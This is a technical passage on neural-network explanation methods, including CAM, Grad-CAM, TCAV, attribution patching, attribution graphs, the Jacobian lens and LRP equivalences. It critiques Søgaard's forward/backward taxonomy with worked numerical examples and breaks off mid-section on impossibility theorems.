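Pruning is most likely to explain the original network when it is done without retraining, because every remaining weight then comes from that network. If the outputs stay the same on the inputs of interest, the remaining weights are sufficient for those outputs. As with activation patching, this doesn't prove that the removed weights did nothing, because another part of the network may do the same job.

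## Methods that need both passes

Every backward method uses some values from the forward pass. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes a software library in which each step back through a layer takes the layer's input and output as well as the signal passed back from the layer above. A plain gradient uses the forward values only to compute derivatives. Most of the methods in this section also include them in the explanation itself, for example by multiplying a derivative by an activation.

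Søgaard's two tests for a backward method, "solely" in his book and "contains" in his paper, disagree about almost all of these methods.

### Class activation maps

A convolutional network applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each set produces one grid of activations, called a *channel* or *activation map*, that shows where a certain pattern occurs.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, turned these maps into explanations with *class activation mapping* (CAM). It works on networks that add up each of the last activation maps over all positions and then compute each class score as a weighted sum of the totals. If Aₖ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and wₖ is the weight from that channel to the class, the score is

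S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ Aₖ(p) = Σₚ Σₖ wₖAₖ(p)

The inner sum on the right, M(p) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(p), is the part of the score that comes from position p. These values form the heat map.

Suppose an image has two positions, left and right, and two channels with activations (4, 0) and (0, 2). If the output weights are 1 and 3, the score is 1·4 + 3·2 = 10 and the heat map is (4, 6). Computing the map takes one forward pass and no derivatives. However, most networks have further layers after the last activation maps. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain, which in most cases made classification 1–2% worse.

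#### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using an average derivative in place of the output weight:

- αₖ = the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(p) over all positions p
- M(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p))

The forward pass provides the activation maps. The backward pass runs only from the class score to the chosen layer. The final ReLU removes positions that count against the class.

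In the two-channel example, the derivative of S with respect to each activation is its channel's output weight, so α is (1, 3) and Grad-CAM gives the same heat map as CAM, (4, 6). Selvaraju and colleagues show that the two methods' weights match on every network CAM applies to, so the maps differ at most by a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

The "contains" test classifies CAM as a forward method and Grad-CAM as a backward one, yet they return the same explanation on these networks. This is an exception to Søgaard's observation 3.5 that no method in one of his four cells can be equivalent to a method in another. Similarly, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) defines a saliency map in two ways, by building up contributions from the pixels and by passing relevance down from the class, and proves that the results are equal. Both calculations add up the same paths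 through the network, but in a different order.

On other networks, averaging the derivatives can discard important information. Suppose a layer has one channel with activations (4, 1), and the later layers subtract the right activation from the left, so the score is 3. The derivatives are 1 and −1, which average to 0. Grad-CAM then returns an empty map, even though the score depends only on this channel.

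Grad-CAM's maps are also coarse, with only 14 × 14 positions for the last convolutional layer of some common networks. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarge the map and multiply it by the output of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation shows fine detail, but its outputs for "cat" and "dog" look nearly identical on a picture containing both, while Grad-CAM separates the two animals.

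Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that further training can change a network's Grad-CAM maps while lowering its accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. They added a penalty on the maps to the training loss. In one version, the retrained networks' maps highlighted the edges of every picture. In another, they trained on pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and the map for each class then highlighted the other object.

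Retraining could have changed how the network works, so an altered map isn't necessarily wrong. But it is hard to believe that a network uses fire engines to recognise elephants. The same attack worked on LRP, so the weakness isn't specific to methods that combine the two passes.

#### Score-CAM

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) argues that a gradient is a poor measure of how much an activation map matters. In one example, the map with the largest Grad-CAM weight covered an animal's head. Keeping only the part of the image that this map highlighted raised the class score less than doing the same with two maps that had smaller weights.

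*Score-CAM* gets its weights by running the network again. It enlarges each activation map to the size of the image, rescales its values to between 0 and 1, multiplies the image by the result, and records the network's class score for the masked image. A layer with 512 channels therefore needs 512 extra forward passes but no backward pass.

The definition of Score-CAM subtracts the score of a baseline image from each of these scores, but the published algorithm then applies softmax across the channels. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the result of softmax, so the baseline score has no effect. Softmax also makes every weight positive, so even a region that counts against the class adds something to the heat map.

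Wang and colleagues tested the heat maps by keeping only the half of each image's pixels with the highest values in the map. The score fell by an average of 31.5% with Score-CAM and 47.8% with Grad-CAM. This test favours Score-CAM to some extent, because Score-CAM also chooses its weights by masking the image and measuring the score.

Researchers have since looked for gradient-free versions that need fewer reruns. According to the 2026 review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Ablation-CAM removes each activation map in turn and measures the change in score, while Ablation-CAM++ and Cluster-CAM save time by grouping the maps. Eigen-CAM uses the main patterns of variation in the activations and needs neither gradients nor scores, so its map can't show why the network chose one class over another.

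#### Combining the passes at every layer

Grad-CAM combines forward and backward values at one layer. *A Forward-Backward Approach for Visualizing Information Flow in Deep Networks* (2017) combines them at every layer of the backward pass. It multiplies each entry of the backward signal by the matching activation and keeps the entry only if the product exceeds a threshold.

In the small network at (2, 1), a signal of 1 passed back from the output becomes 3 at the first hidden unit and 2 at the second. Their activations are 1 and 0, so multiplying each signal by its unit's activation gives 3 and 0. A threshold of 1 would therefore keep only the first unit's signal. Here the activations determine which parts of the signal continue, whereas Grad-CAM uses them only at the end.

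### Derivatives along a concept

*Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV) measures whether a concept that the user chooses, such as stripes, affects a prediction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe four steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network forward on both sets, record one layer's activations and fit a linear classifier that separates them. The *concept activation vector* v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.
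3. For each image of a class, such as zebras, take the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations. Multiply it by v, entry by entry, and add up the products.
4. Report the share of images for which this sum is positive.

The sum in the third step is a *directional derivative*, the rate at which the score would change if the activations moved a small distance in the direction v.

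For example, suppose that the classifier gives v = (−0.6, 0.8) for the sums z₁ and z₂ in the small network. Four inputs give these results:

| Input | Gradient of y with respect to z | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (3, 0) | −1.8 |
| (4, 1) | (3, 2) | −0.2 |
| (2, 3) | (0, 2) | 1.6 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Only one of the four derivatives is positive, so the TCAV score is 0.25. The score depends only on the sign of each derivative, so −0.2 counts the same as −1.8.

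Probes tend to find information that the network doesn't use, and TCAV partly overcomes this problem. The derivative for the extra hidden unit h₃, whose output weight was 0, is also 0, so TCAV would correctly show that h₃ has no effect. But if h₁ and h₃ tend to rise together in the examples, the classifier's direction might also include h₁, and the derivative would then include the effect of h₁.

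Any set of images produces a vector, even if the images have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the vector, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. They accept a concept only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

They describe TCAV as a global perturbation method, while Søgaard placed it inconsistently. TCAV is hard to place partly because the definition of a directional derivative doesn't require a backward pass. One could add 0.001·v to the activations, run the rest of the network again and divide the change in score by 0.001. This would give almost the same number using only forward passes.

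Zhang's review, *Explainable Natural Language Processing, by Anders Søgaard*, notes that concept activation never became as popular for language as for images, because the relevant concepts are harder to treat as continuous in language.

### Building an input with gradients

*Activation maximisation* searches for an input that strongly activates a unit, a class score or a direction in a layer. Simonyan and colleagues' search for an image that a network strongly associates with a class is an early example. Each step runs the network forward, takes the gradient of the chosen activation a with respect to the input, and changes the input by

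x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η is the step size. The weights stay fixed. Kim and colleagues started from a random image and used this method to check their concept vectors. The vectors for "knitted texture", "corgi" and "Siberian husky" produced patterns that resembled those concepts.

The result can depend on the starting point. If we maximise the small network's output y from (2, 1) with η = 0.1, the gradient of (3, −3) moves the input to (2.3, 0.7), where y is 4.8. Every later step also raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same amount, so x₁ + x₂ stays at 3 and the second hidden unit never switches on. Starting from (2, 3) activates only the second unit, and starting from (1, 2) leaves the input unchanged because the gradient is zero. Since y can also rise without limit, in practice the search needs a restriction on the input.

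The final formula for activation maximisation contains no activations, only a starting input and a series of gradients, so the method counts as backward by both tests if one reads "solely" loosely. It also challenges Søgaard's observation 3.1, that local backward methods always assign scores to the input, because it produces a new input instead. His definition of an inductive function requires an objective over a model and a sample of data. Activation maximisation needs no sample, so fitting the input to an objective does not seem enough to make it global in his scheme.

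### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a new forward pass for each activation it replaces. In 2023 Neel Nanda proposed *attribution patching*, which estimates all these effects at once. If a is an activation in the original run and a′ is its value in the other run, the estimate is

(a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a

with the derivative taken in the original run. Two forward passes provide a and a′, and one backward pass provides the derivative for every activation in the network. When a is a list of numbers, one multiplies matching entries and adds the products.

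Suppose the original input is (2, 1), with a score of 3, and the other input is (2, 3). The second run has z₁ = −1, z₂ = 1 and hidden activations of (0, 1). Patching each value separately gives:

| Value replaced | Derivative | Estimated change in y | True change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁, from 1 to −1 | 3 | −6 | −3 |
| z₂, from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| h₁, from 1 to 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| h₂, from 0 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

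The estimate for z₁ is twice the true effect because the derivative is 3 only while the ReLU is on. Lowering z₁ from 1 to 0 reduces y by 3, but lowering it from 0 to −1 has no effect because the ReLU already returns 0. The estimate uses a slope of 3 for the whole change.

The error for z₂ is more serious in a search for important activations. The gate for z₂ starts shut, so the derivative is 0 and the estimate misses the effect entirely. Both estimates for the hidden activations are exact because y is a weighted sum of them. The accuracy of the estimate for the same patch therefore depends on whether one measures it before or after the nonlinear function.

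#### AtP*

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two causes of missed effects in attribution patching on language models. Their revised method, AtP*, addresses both.

One cause is the softmax in attention layers. Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 6 and 0, which give them weights of about 0.998 and 0.002. If a patch lowers the first score to −6, the first weight falls by 0.995. But the softmax is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.03. AtP* recalculates the attention weights exactly after such a patch and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

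The other cause is cancellation. An activation's estimated effect on the output might be +1 directly and −1 through a later layer, for a total of 0. But if the true effect through the later layer were −0.5, the patch would raise the output by 0.5. AtP* repeats the backward pass while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the later layer in this example leaves an estimate of 1, so the activation no longer looks unimportant. The average doesn't show whether the effect is positive or negative.

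Kramár and colleagues found that AtP* approximated activation patching better than the original AtP did. Neither of the changes AtP* makes would correct the −6 in the small network, because that network has no attention and no cancelling paths.

#### Integrated gradients on edges

Attribution patching can also score an *edge*, the connection from one component to a later one. It multiplies the change in the first component's output by the gradient at the second component's input. Because the components of a transformer add their outputs to a shared hidden state, one set of changes and one set of gradients are enough to score every edge.

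In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced the gradient from a single run with the average gradient over several inputs between the two original ones. They found that the resulting *circuits*, small sets of edges meant to account for a behaviour, reproduced the model's behaviour more faithfully than circuits from ordinary attribution patching.

The average also corrects the errors in the worked example. On the straight line from (2, 1) to (2, 3), the derivative with respect to z₁ is 3 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1.5. This gives the correct estimate, 1.5·(−2) = −3. For z₂, the average derivative is 1, which gives the correct estimate of 2.

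Using only a few points leaves some error. Five points at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way give −2.4 for z₁. In a larger network, even the exact average may not match activation patching, because all the activations change together along this line, whereas a patch changes one and lets the others respond.

#### Relevance patching

*RelP* (2025) keeps the multiplication by a′ − a but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. It still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The change matters most in layers such as normalisation, where LRP uses special rules.

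In the earlier normalisation example, dividing (3, 4) by its root mean square gave a first output of 0.85. Suppose a patch replaces the 3 with 0. The output falls by 0.85, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.54. LRP treats the divisor as a constant and correctly predicts 0.85. If the patch instead doubles both activations to (6, 8), the output doesn't change. The gradient correctly predicts no change, but LRP predicts a rise of 0.85. Treating the divisor as a constant is therefore a better approximation for some patches than for others.

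RelP tested attribution patching and relevance patching on sentences in which a model has to work out who received something, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For the outputs of the MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. A high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, though, and these figures come from one model and one task.

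On the small network, relevance patching still gives −6 for z₁, because the LRP coefficient there equals the gradient when the denominators include the biases. Integrated gradients accounts for a slope that changes between the two runs, while relevance patching changes the backward-pass rules at particular layers.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) also traces how internal features affect each other, and draws the result for one prompt as an *attribution graph*.

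The features come from a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It takes the hidden state before each MLP as input and learns to reproduce the outputs of that MLP and later ones using few active features. The transcoder can then replace the MLPs, but the largest version chose the same next token as the original model on only about half of a varied set of prompts. The method therefore adds correction terms for each prompt to restore the original values.

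The method then freezes the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at the values they had on the forward pass. With these fixed, the route from one feature to the input of another contains only weighted sums. A backward pass from the second feature's input finds the derivative with respect to the first feature, and the graph gives the connection between them the value

(activation of the first feature) × (derivative along the frozen route)

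In the small network's first hidden unit, for example, the connection from x₁ has a value of 2·1 = 2 and the one from x₂ has a value of 1·(−1) = −1, which add up to z₁ = 1. These values are exact because the route is linear, unlike the route in attribution patching that passes through a ReLU.

However, the derivatives describe the frozen model, so they leave out any effect a feature has by changing which tokens the model attends to. If an earlier feature makes an attention head attend to the right word, the graph can show information moving from that word but not why the head attended to it. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also changed features in the original model to check parts of their graphs.

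*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a similar idea without learned features. It calculates a "detached Jacobian", a table of derivatives that describes a language model as a linear function at one input, and uses it to break down how Llama 3.2 3B predicts the next token. Freezing the small network's gates at (2, 1) likewise gives 3x₁ − 3x₂, which is correct only while those gates stay the same.

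### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the *Jacobian lens*. Like the logit lens, it turns a hidden state into a ranked list of tokens. Building the lens requires derivatives, but applying it to a hidden state does not.

A *Jacobian* is a table containing the derivative of every entry in one list with respect to every entry in another. To build the lens, the researchers take backward passes from the final hidden state to the hidden state at layer ℓ. They average the tables over 1,000 prompts, over starting positions in each prompt, and over the same and later positions in the final layer:

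Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

This produces one matrix for each layer. To read a new hidden state, they run the model forward to that layer, multiply the state by the matrix, and then apply the model's usual normalisation and unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The averaging is meant to separate an activation's general tendency to make the model say a word from its role in one prompt. In the small network, the gradients with respect to z at the four inputs in the TCAV table average (1.5, 1). At (2, 1), z is (1, −1), so a similar lens gives 1.5·1 + 1·(−1) = 0.5, although the actual output is 3. The lens includes z₂, whose gate is shut on this input, because z₂ affects the output on other inputs. The lens can therefore differ from the output without being wrong.

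In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts". "Halfway" and "done" appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the readings became predictions of the next token. The readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

Stronger evidence that the model uses these words comes from changing the hidden states. The paper reports that when researchers suppressed the parts of them that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex internal reasoning. The lens has separate directions only for single-token concepts, though the paper describes extensions for longer phrases.

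The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, but that matrix is trained to predict the model's final output. If two hidden units always had the same value but only one affected the output, the tuned lens could use either to make its prediction. The Jacobian lens would give no weight to the unit without an effect, because the output's derivatives with respect to it would be zero.

### Which network the gradients go through

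Sparse autoencoders and transcoders, like probes, are trained with gradients that don't pass through the network under study, so training them doesn't make a method backward-pass.

| Tool | What gradients train | Derivatives of the explained network in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The probe | None |
| Sparse autoencoder | The autoencoder | None |
| Tuned lens | The lens | None |
| TCAV | Possibly the concept classifier | Yes, along the concept direction |
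| Attribution graph | The transcoder | Yes, with attention and normalisation frozen |
| Jacobian lens | Nothing | Yes, averaged over many prompts |

The tuned lens is a borderline case because its matrix comes before the model's own normalisation and unembedding steps, so the training signal has to pass back through both to reach it. Taken literally, the "contains" test would make the tuned lens a backward method. It makes more sense to ask whether the explanation uses derivatives of the explained network than whether a training signal ever passed through part of it.

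With that refinement, and with "solely" applied to the quantities a method combines in its last step, the two tests classify the methods as follows:

| Method | Forward step | Backward step | "Solely" | "Contains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Activation maps | None | Forward | Forward |
| Score-CAM | Activation maps and masked reruns | None | Forward | Forward |
| Grad-CAM | Activation maps | Average derivative for each map | Forward | Backward |
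| TCAV | Activations for the concept classifier | Derivative along the concept | Forward | Backward |
| Activation maximisation | A run at each new input | Gradient that changes the input | Backward | Backward |
| Attribution patching and its repairs | Activations in two runs | Gradient or LRP coefficient | Forward | Backward |
| Attribution graph | Feature activations and frozen values | Derivatives between features | Forward | Backward |
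| Jacobian lens | Hidden state to be read | Average Jacobian | Forward | Backward |

The "solely" test groups Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, even though Wang and colleagues designed Score-CAM to avoid gradients. The "contains" test separates the two but groups Grad-CAM with a plain gradient. Neither test has a category for explanations that combine activations and derivatives.

### Can backward methods compare layers?

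Backward Lens contradicts Søgaard's observation 3.4, that only forward methods are useful for comparing layers on individual inputs. Counterexamples existed before he published the observation.

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM at different depths of a ResNet and found that its maps became much worse at distinguishing classes as the layers got shallower. Grad-CAM is local in Søgaard's sense because it fits no parameters and can explain a single image. It is also backward by the test given in the paper that reports the observation.

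Grad-CAM is a forward method under the "solely" test, so one could use that test to defend the observation against Grad-CAM, but not against plain gradients or LRP. Heo and colleagues displayed both at a late hidden layer instead of at the input. They weren't trying to compare layers, so this isn't a direct counterexample to 3.4, but it does contradict the claim Søgaard based it on, that local backward methods score only the input.

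Attribution patching also compares layers. Given a pair of inputs, it uses a single backward pass to estimate the effect of replacing the hidden state at every layer and position. TCAV and the Jacobian lens can compare layers too, but they are weaker counterexamples because they depend on a sample of data. TCAV is global by Søgaard's definition, and the Jacobian lens is global by the version of the definition in his book.

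Observation 3.4 is therefore false under the paper's definition of a backward method. Reading a score at a hidden layer takes less computation than producing a saliency map, because the backward pass can stop at that layer.

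## Whether the two kinds compute different things

Søgaard's observation 3.5 rules out equivalence between methods in different cells, because the cells are built from different kinds of function. But different procedures can give the same result, as CAM and Grad-CAM do on some networks.

By "equivalent", Søgaard seems to mean that two methods give equal scores, because he cites earlier results about equal scores as equivalences that are already known. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), which he cites for one of these results, also contains an equivalence between methods in different cells. The observation would hold if "equivalent" meant "made of the same steps", but then LRP and gradient times input would not be equivalent either, although both are in the local backward cell.

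### Equal scores within the backward class

Ancona and colleagues rewrite LRP's ε-rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as ordinary backpropagation with one change. Let f be the nonlinear function, z its input, and z⁰ the value of z at the baseline. The methods multiply the backward signal by different factors at f:

- Gradient times input uses the slope, f′(z).
- The ε-rule uses f(z)/z.
- The Rescale rule uses [f(z) − f(z⁰)]/(z − z⁰).

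At the end, each method multiplies the result by the input or by its difference from the baseline.

For ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, like the gate, so LRP with biases in its denominators matches gradient times input on ReLU networks as long as ε is negligible. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) compares how the two methods divide up the terms of a Taylor expansion and also concludes that they are essentially the same. The ε-rule matches the Rescale rule with a baseline of 0 if the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, because z⁰ is then 0 everywhere.

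With other nonlinear functions, the factors can differ widely. For the hyperbolic tangent at z = 2, the slope is about 0.07 and f(z)/z is about 0.48. For the sigmoid at z = 0.1, the slope is about 0.25 and f(z)/z is about 5.2. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule failed to produce meaningful scores on networks with sigmoids.

### Equal scores across the two classes

On a linear model, the equality also holds for occlusion, which needs only forward passes. If y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b, the derivative with respect to x₁ is a₁, so gradient times input gives x₁ a score of a₁x₁. Occlusion gives the same score, because replacing x₁ with 0 lowers y by a₁x₁. Ancona and colleagues prove that integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the ε-rule give this score too.

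Real networks sometimes come close to this case. Ancona and colleagues trained a shallow network and a recurrent network to classify film reviews, and both reached 87.3% accuracy. For each method, they removed random groups of words and compared the change in output with the sum of those words' scores. On the shallow network, the two quantities correlated almost perfectly for every method and nearly every group size, which suggests that each word contributed independently of its context. The methods diverged on the recurrent network.

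The linear result follows from a more general connection. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 is also the input multiplied by an average derivative:

y(x) − y(x with xᵢ = 0) = xᵢ · (average of ∂y/∂xᵢ as xᵢ goes from 0 to its actual value)

Occlusion changes one input and keeps the others fixed. In the small network at (2, 1), as x₁ goes from 0 to 2, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 0 while x₁ is below 1 and 3 afterwards. Its average is 1.5, and multiplying that by the change of 2 in x₁ gives the occlusion score, 3. Integrated gradients also averages this derivative, but along a path that moves all the inputs together, and its score for x₁ is 6. The two methods agree whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, even if those functions are curved, because the derivative with respect to one input then doesn't depend on the others.

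### A proof for SmoothGrad and a form of LIME

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove an equality between SmoothGrad and *C-LIME*, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. The equality does not require the network to be linear. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, runs the network on each noisy copy and fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares. Unlike ordinary LIME, it weights every copy equally and does not penalize complexity.

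The proof is easiest to follow with one input, x. Let a be a noisy copy of x, drawn from a Gaussian with mean x, variance σ² and density p(a), and let E be the average over all such copies.

1. C-LIME chooses w and b to minimise E[(wa + b − f(a))²]. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = E[f(a)] − wx.
2. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and substituting this b gives w(E[a²] − x²) = E[a·f(a)] − x·E[f(a)]. The bracket on the left is the variance σ², and the right-hand side is the covariance of a and f(a). So w = cov(a, f(a))/σ².
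3. SmoothGrad returns the average slope, E[f′(a)] = ∫ f′(a)p(a) da. Integration by parts turns this into −∫ f(a)p′(a) da.
4. For a Gaussian, p′(a) = −(a − x)p(a)/σ². Substituting this gives E[(a − x)f(a)]/σ², which is again cov(a, f(a))/σ².

With several inputs, the covariance matrix of the noise replaces σ². The result requires f to have a derivative almost everywhere, with a finite average, and ReLU networks meet this condition. In the earlier saturation example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, SmoothGrad with σ = 1 gave about 0.16. Fitting a straight line to the outputs under the same noise also gives a slope of about 0.16, without differentiating the network.

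Step 4 depends on the noise being Gaussian. For example, if f(a) = a³, x = 0 and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, the average slope is 1 but the fitted line has a slope of 0.6. Adding a penalty λw² to C-LIME's objective also breaks the equality, because it multiplies w by σ²/(σ² + λ), which is 1/2 when σ² and λ are both 1.

The equality also holds only on average over the noise. In experiments on three datasets with 2, 11 and 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found that the two explanations nearly matched after about 100 samples. Images need many more, because a least-squares fit has a unique answer only when there are more samples than features. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels would need more than 150,000 samples. Covert and Lee give 50 as a typical number for SmoothGrad, so in normal use the two methods would not agree on images.

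Even so, this result covers methods from different classes in Søgaard's taxonomy. SmoothGrad is local and backward, while C-LIME is forward, whether it is classed as local, as Søgaard classes LIME, or as global because it fits parameters.

### Eight methods as local function approximation

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extends the comparison to eight methods. It describes each as fitting a linear function g to the network f over a set of altered inputs, called a *neighbourhood*. The methods differ in their neighbourhood and in the loss they minimise. The loss can be *squared error*, which compares the outputs of f and g, or *gradient matching*, which compares their gradients.

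| Method | Søgaard's side | Altered inputs | Loss | Scores on a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Backward | Gaussian noise, shrinking to zero | Gradient matching | Weights |
| SmoothGrad | Backward | Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | Weights |
| C-LIME | Forward | Gaussian noise | Squared error | Weights |
| Gradient times input | Backward | Whole input scaled by almost 1 | Gradient matching | Weights times inputs |
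| Integrated gradients | Backward | Whole input scaled by 0 to 1 | Gradient matching | Weights times inputs |
| LIME | Forward | Random features set to 0 | Squared error | Weights times inputs |
| KernelSHAP | Forward | Random features set to 0, with Shapley weighting | Squared error | Weights times inputs |
| Occlusion | Forward | One feature set to 0 | Squared error | Weights times inputs |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by a weighted fit. The baseline is 0 for every method that uses one.

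The gradient-matching rows are weaker evidence of a connection than the proof for C-LIME. The gradient of a linear function is its list of weights, and the list with the smallest average squared distance from a set of gradients is their average. SmoothGrad is defined as such an average, so saying that it minimises this loss restates its definition. The fit also still needs the network's derivatives, so forward-pass and backward-pass methods still differ in the loss they use. The proof for C-LIME shows that a method with a different loss has the same expected answer as SmoothGrad.

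Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and compared seven explanation methods on 100 test cases. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations. Integrated gradients and gradient times input were closer to LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion than to the other two gradient methods. These groups match the last column of the table rather than the division into forward and backward methods. Other datasets and networks gave similar results, but all the networks were small and all the data was tabular.

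An example from Ancona and colleagues shows why the last column matters. Suppose an investor puts x₁ = $100,000 into one investment and x₂ = $1,000 into another, and their future capital is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The weights, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar adds more in the second investment. The products of weight and amount, $105,000 and $10,000, show that the first contributes more to the total. Both answers are correct, and one can compute each with or without a backward pass.

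Han and colleagues leave out guided backpropagation, the deconvnet, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LRP. One of their reasons is that methods with modified propagation rules lack implementation invariance, so their scores depend on more than the function being approximated. Excluding all of LRP is too strict, because one version of it matches gradient times input, which is one of the eight methods their framework covers. But the other exclusions mean that the framework unifies only some of the backward-pass methods.

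They also prove that no linear explanation can be accurate everywhere unless the network itself is linear. For any explanation that fits one neighbourhood, they find the input where its error is largest and build a second neighbourhood that contains that input. For the small network, the explanation 3x₁ − 3x₂ is exact near (2, 1) but wrong at (4, 1). The theorem applies to linear explanations found by any method.

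### Derivatives without a backward pass

The equalities so far rely on special models or on averages over noise. A plain derivative has a simpler link to the forward pass, because *forward-mode differentiation* computes it in the same sweep as the activations. It does this by recording how fast each value changes as the input moves in a chosen direction.

For the small network at (2, 1), take the direction (1, 0), in which x₁ rises and x₂ stays fixed:

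| Quantity | Value | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| z₁ = x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| z₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 4 | −1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| h₁ | 1 | Gate open: 1 |
| h₂ | 0 | Gate shut: 0 |
| y = 3h₁ + 2h₂ | 3 | 3·1 + 2·0 = 3 |

The result is dy = 3, the same derivative that the backward pass gave for x₁. A second sweep in the direction (0, 1) gives −3, which completes the gradient. The two methods give the same derivatives on any network, but forward mode needs one sweep per input, while a backward pass finds the derivatives for all inputs at once.

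A *finite difference* is the change in output divided by a small change in input, such as the 0.3/0.1 = 3 from the first section. Computing it takes only two forward runs. On a ReLU network, it equals the derivative exactly for any step that doesn't open or close a gate. Raising x₁ by 2 opens the second gate, and the ratio becomes (11 − 3)/2 = 4. With smooth nonlinear functions there is usually a small error, and if the step is very small, the computer's rounding also makes the result less accurate.

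Finite differences and plain gradients provide a direct counterexample to observation 3.5. A finite difference consists of two forward functions, one with an altered input, so it is a local forward method by Søgaard's definitions. The plain gradient is a local backward method. On a ReLU network, the two methods give equal scores at any input where no gate is at its switching point, provided the step is small enough. Forward-mode differentiation also counts as forward by his definitions, since it contains no backward function.

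The same applies to methods built from derivatives, such as integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and TCAV, and even to LRP. Replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with f(z)/z in the forward sweep above still gives 3 for x₁, and multiplying by the input gives LRP's score of 6. In general, LRP passes down fractions that depend only on the forward pass, so they can be multiplied together starting from either end.

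In guided backpropagation and the deconvnet, the backward direction is part of the definition of the scores, whereas for most other backward methods it is a choice of algorithm. At each ReLU, these two methods discard the signal from above if it is negative. A forward sweep from the input x₁ can't apply this rule because it reaches each hidden unit before it has any information about the weights above that unit. One could measure each hidden unit's effect on the output by finite differences, but one would still have to apply the rule from the top layer down.

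### What equal scores leave open

A defender of Søgaard's classification can reply that two procedures can differ even when their outputs are equal, and the intermediate results support this. In the forward sweep, the entry for z₂ is 1 because raising x₁ raises z₂. In the backward pass, the derivative at z₂ is 0 because a small change to z₂ has no effect on y. The two procedures agree on dy/dx₁, but the forward sweep computes one input's effect on every unit, while the backward pass computes every unit's effect on one output. Someone looking for the hidden units that matter to a prediction would want the backward results, and would need a separate forward sweep from each unit to reproduce them.

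The reply is also right about the equalities that need a linear model or an average over noise. For the small network at (2, 1), with a baseline of 0, gradient times input gives (6, −3), occlusion gives (3, −3), and Shapley values are (4.5, −1.5). A proof that the three methods agree on linear models doesn't help someone decide which of these results to believe. But the reply doesn't justify observation 3.5, because a derivative is exactly the same however one computes it.

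### An impossibility theorem that covers both sides

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) group the same methods differently in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers any method that satisfies both completeness and *linearity*. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of functions that each take one input, each input's score depends only on the function of that input.

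SHAP, which needs only forward passes, and integrated gradients both have these properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, the scores from a method with these properties can't generally do better than random guessing at showing how the model behaves near an input. This includes whether raising a feature raises the output, and whether the feature has any effect at all.

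Two functions of one input show where the problem comes from:

- f(x) = x/2
- g(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x − 1.5)

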